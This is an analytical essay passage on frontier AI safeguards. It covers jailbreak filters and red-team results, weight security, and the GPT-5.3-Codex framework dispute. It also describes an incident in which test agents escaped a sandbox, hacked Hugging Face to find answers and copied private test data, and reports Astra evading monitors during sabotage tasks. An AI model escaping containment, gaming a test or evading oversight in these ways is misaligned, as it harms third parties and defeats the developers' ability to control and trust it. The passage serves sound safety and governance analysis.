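Suppose releasing the model would bring $1 billion in benefits. If safeguards prevent half the loss, the developer should release the model when *p* is 5% and hold it back when *p* is 35%, so the decision still depends on the verdict. If safeguards prevent 90% of the loss, the developer should release it in both cases.

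To use this argument, a developer needs evidence about *r*, but tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of models. When testers fail to get past a filter, either the filter is strong or the testers did not try hard enough.

### Anthropic's evidence for its filters

Anthropic did not estimate *r*. It wrote that nobody could yet quantify the risk with confidence, and it interpreted its own standard as requiring "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get a model to answer questions in a forbidden area. Almost anyone could find and use such a jailbreak when Anthropic wrote the standard.

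Its main evidence came from a public challenge that tested an earlier version of the filters with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that the four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced as much detail as an unguarded model on most questions.

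These results show that the filters greatly raised the effort required. Fifty hours will put off a curious user but is a small part of a months-long project. An attacker would also need the skill of those four testers, or would have to get the method from someone with that skill.

Answers from successful jailbreaks were also less complete, earning about 70% as many points for detail across the eight questions as the unguarded model's answers. Anthropic thought much of this gap arose because testers moved on as soon as they had a passing score. If so, the results understate what the jailbreaks could produce, and a more persistent attacker might have got fuller answers with the same methods.

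Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience had to write a plan for acquiring a virus. Those using a model without safeguards did significantly better than those with only the internet. A third group used a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. This group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day, which suggests that the jailbreak made the model much less useful. But with eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak has this effect.

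The filters Anthropic released were smaller than the ones in the public challenge and blocked fewer legitimate requests, so they might have been easier to defeat. In an automated test using earlier attacks, however, the released version blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a version that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. This shows that Anthropic had improved its defence against known methods, but it is weaker evidence of how well the filters would block new ones.

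Anthropic relied partly on responding quickly to new jailbreak methods. It pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and retrains its filters on variations of the attacks it learns about. In one experiment, this retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training a new filter took less than an hour, though deploying it could take days.

Anthropic expected strong universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which allows up to 36 to 73 days a year. An attacker who needs help throughout a project would be blocked most of the time, but one who could get everything in a single day would only have to wait. If a jailbreak were available on 10% of days, with each day independent of the others, the chance of at least one such day in a month would be about 96% (1 − 0.9^30). These days would probably cluster,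 which lowers the figure, but the argument still depends heavily on how long an attacker needs the model. Anthropic said it could not be confident about this.

In its 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted the model as robust only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attacks. This score falls as the number of attempts grows, whereas pass@k rises. A defence that stops 99% of independent attempts has only about a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row (0.99^100). OpenAI reported that Astra did better than earlier models, including against automated attackers that it had not used in training. It tested the model without the extra filters in its products, so the complete system should be harder to defeat. Developers can also ban a user who keeps trying, which the formula doesn't account for.

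### Four companies' safeguards compared

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, but that safeguards made the models safe to offer. Stein-Perlman compared what the companies had published about their filters and protection against theft. He thinks security level 3 (SL3) was appropriate for the models of that time, because criminals might steal and spread the weights, and that protection against states requires SL5.

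| Developer | Filters against misuse | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable plan and decent evidence of robustness, but not a complete safety case | Adequate if its claims are true, but with a dubious exclusion for some insiders |
| OpenAI | Similar, with somewhat weaker evidence | No statement of which attackers it can stop; probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | A credible claim of SL2, which is too low |
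| xAI | Unexplained filters and doubtful claims | A "very implausible" claim to stop motivated non-state thieves |

His security ratings are partly guesses, because companies publish little that an outsider could check. Companies have a better reason to keep security details secret than to withhold most test results, since the details could help a thief. But this secrecy leaves the public with little reason to believe the companies' security claims. The precautionary argument needs both security against theft and filters against misuse, because even a good filter does nothing once an attacker has a private copy of the model.

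Stein-Perlman considered misuse through a company's own service a fairly small problem that developers largely know how to solve. He was more concerned about misaligned models and theft by states, and thought the companies were much less prepared for both.

### Stolen and published weights

In May 2025, Anthropic listed criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies among the groups its ASL-3 security should stop from stealing model weights. It had added more than 100 security controls. For example, staff needed a colleague's approval to access the weights, and the company had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that stored them.

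Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard. According to Greenblatt, the standard no longer required protection against employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic calls these people sophisticated insiders and includes anyone who can request temporary access. Greenblatt did not know how many employees this covered but thought it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that organised criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its employees may be vulnerable to outsiders too.

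Anthropic called the change minor. According to Greenblatt, the company reasoned that theft contributed little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the risks from a model able to replace an entry-level researcher did not depend on theft. Greenblatt disagreed on both points, arguing that somebody might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

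Anthropic's approval rule partly addresses the concern about hacked accounts, because one stolen account should not be enough to reach the weights. It does not explain why Anthropic changed the standard just before having to meet it. Greenblatt worried that the company might have failed the old standard, though he accepted that it could have complied through temporary measures.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Greenblatt, argued that a company may understand a risk better as a decision approaches, and may then reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt answered that one purpose of publishing a policy is to let people comment before it takes effect. Both points are fair, but a late change helps the precautionary argument only if outsiders can check the reasons for it. In this case, outsiders did not know how many people the exclusion covered.

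Filters cannot protect a model once its developer publishes the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that passing its safeguard tests might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights, because users could probably remove the protections through fine-tuning. The main precaution left is to withhold the weights, and whether that is worth losing the benefits of release depends on what the model can do. This is why OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss mattered so much.

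In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) guessed that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly because of a small chance of a pandemic. He valued the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and stressed how uncertain the estimate was. He still thought the benefits probably outweighed the harm, because open models help outside researchers work on the risk of losing control of AI. But he considered it unacceptable for a company to publish a model without testing it properly for these dangers.

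Developers could also leave dangerous virology out of the training data. Greenblatt guessed that this might reduce the risk by only a factor of two or three, since an attacker could add some of the knowledge back. The developer would still need a good test of the retrained model to find out how much protection remained.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and internal safeguards

A developer usually works with a model for some time before releasing it, often without the filters that customers will get. OpenAI's framework requires protection against misaligned behavior when the company makes heavy internal use of a model it rates High. A dispute over this rule began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming.

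OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and said it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project objected that these safeguards did not appear to include the protections against misalignment, which are meant to guard against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it. It said the extra protections applied only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

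OpenAI had been cautious about one ability but required evidence of another, long-range autonomy, before adding the remaining safeguards. Gallagher writes that the company admitted it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. If so, the lack of evidence gave little reason to leave those safeguards out. Gallagher adds that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Adler both found the framework's wording clear, and that no independent body could settle the dispute before release.

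### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI rated a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, this was because Sol could find flaws and parts of an attack, but in tests it could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. In its preview of Sol, OpenAI qualified this finding as holding "under the conditions tested" and noted that benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model.

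In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test, on several models when some of them escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model of about Sol's size that the company never intended to release. Sol's agents played a smaller part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private test data to a public page.

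Some critics thought the research model must have reached Critical. OpenAI did not answer directly when Nolan (2026) asked about this for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the critics, but acknowledged that the flaws might not have been severe enough to meet the definition. The incident therefore does not prove that OpenAI's verdict on Sol was wrong, especially since another model did most of the work.

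OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face shows how much a test's results can depend on its conditions. OpenAI had meant to test most of the agents separately, but the agents improvised a message board and shared discoveries, which let them do far more than any one could alone. OpenAI also found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove most of the activity. A test that isolated the agents and limited their reasoning could have missed the ability altogether. However, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack.

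OpenAI had turned off the filters that block risky hacking to measure the models' full ability. This is good elicitation, but it requires a developer to secure a test before knowing how capable the models are. The developer could instead prepare for the most dangerous result it thinks plausible, in which case better elicitation requires stronger containment.

Containing a model during a capability test need not lower its score, because monitors like those OpenAI later used on Astra can stay on while the filters are off. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its internal work but not on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because investigators had improved their monitors using what they learned from the incident.

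An alert also helps only if staff act on it. An internal team had noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It now requires staff to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol whenever they train or test it with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune reports that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face alone, since it was also preparing for Astra.

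The 30-minute rule makes precaution the default during a test, but OpenAI still has to judge which models are as capable as Sol. If it underestimates a new model's capability, the monitoring requirement may not apply. The monitors can also fail. Astra sometimes evaded them when OpenAI told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks and avoid detection.
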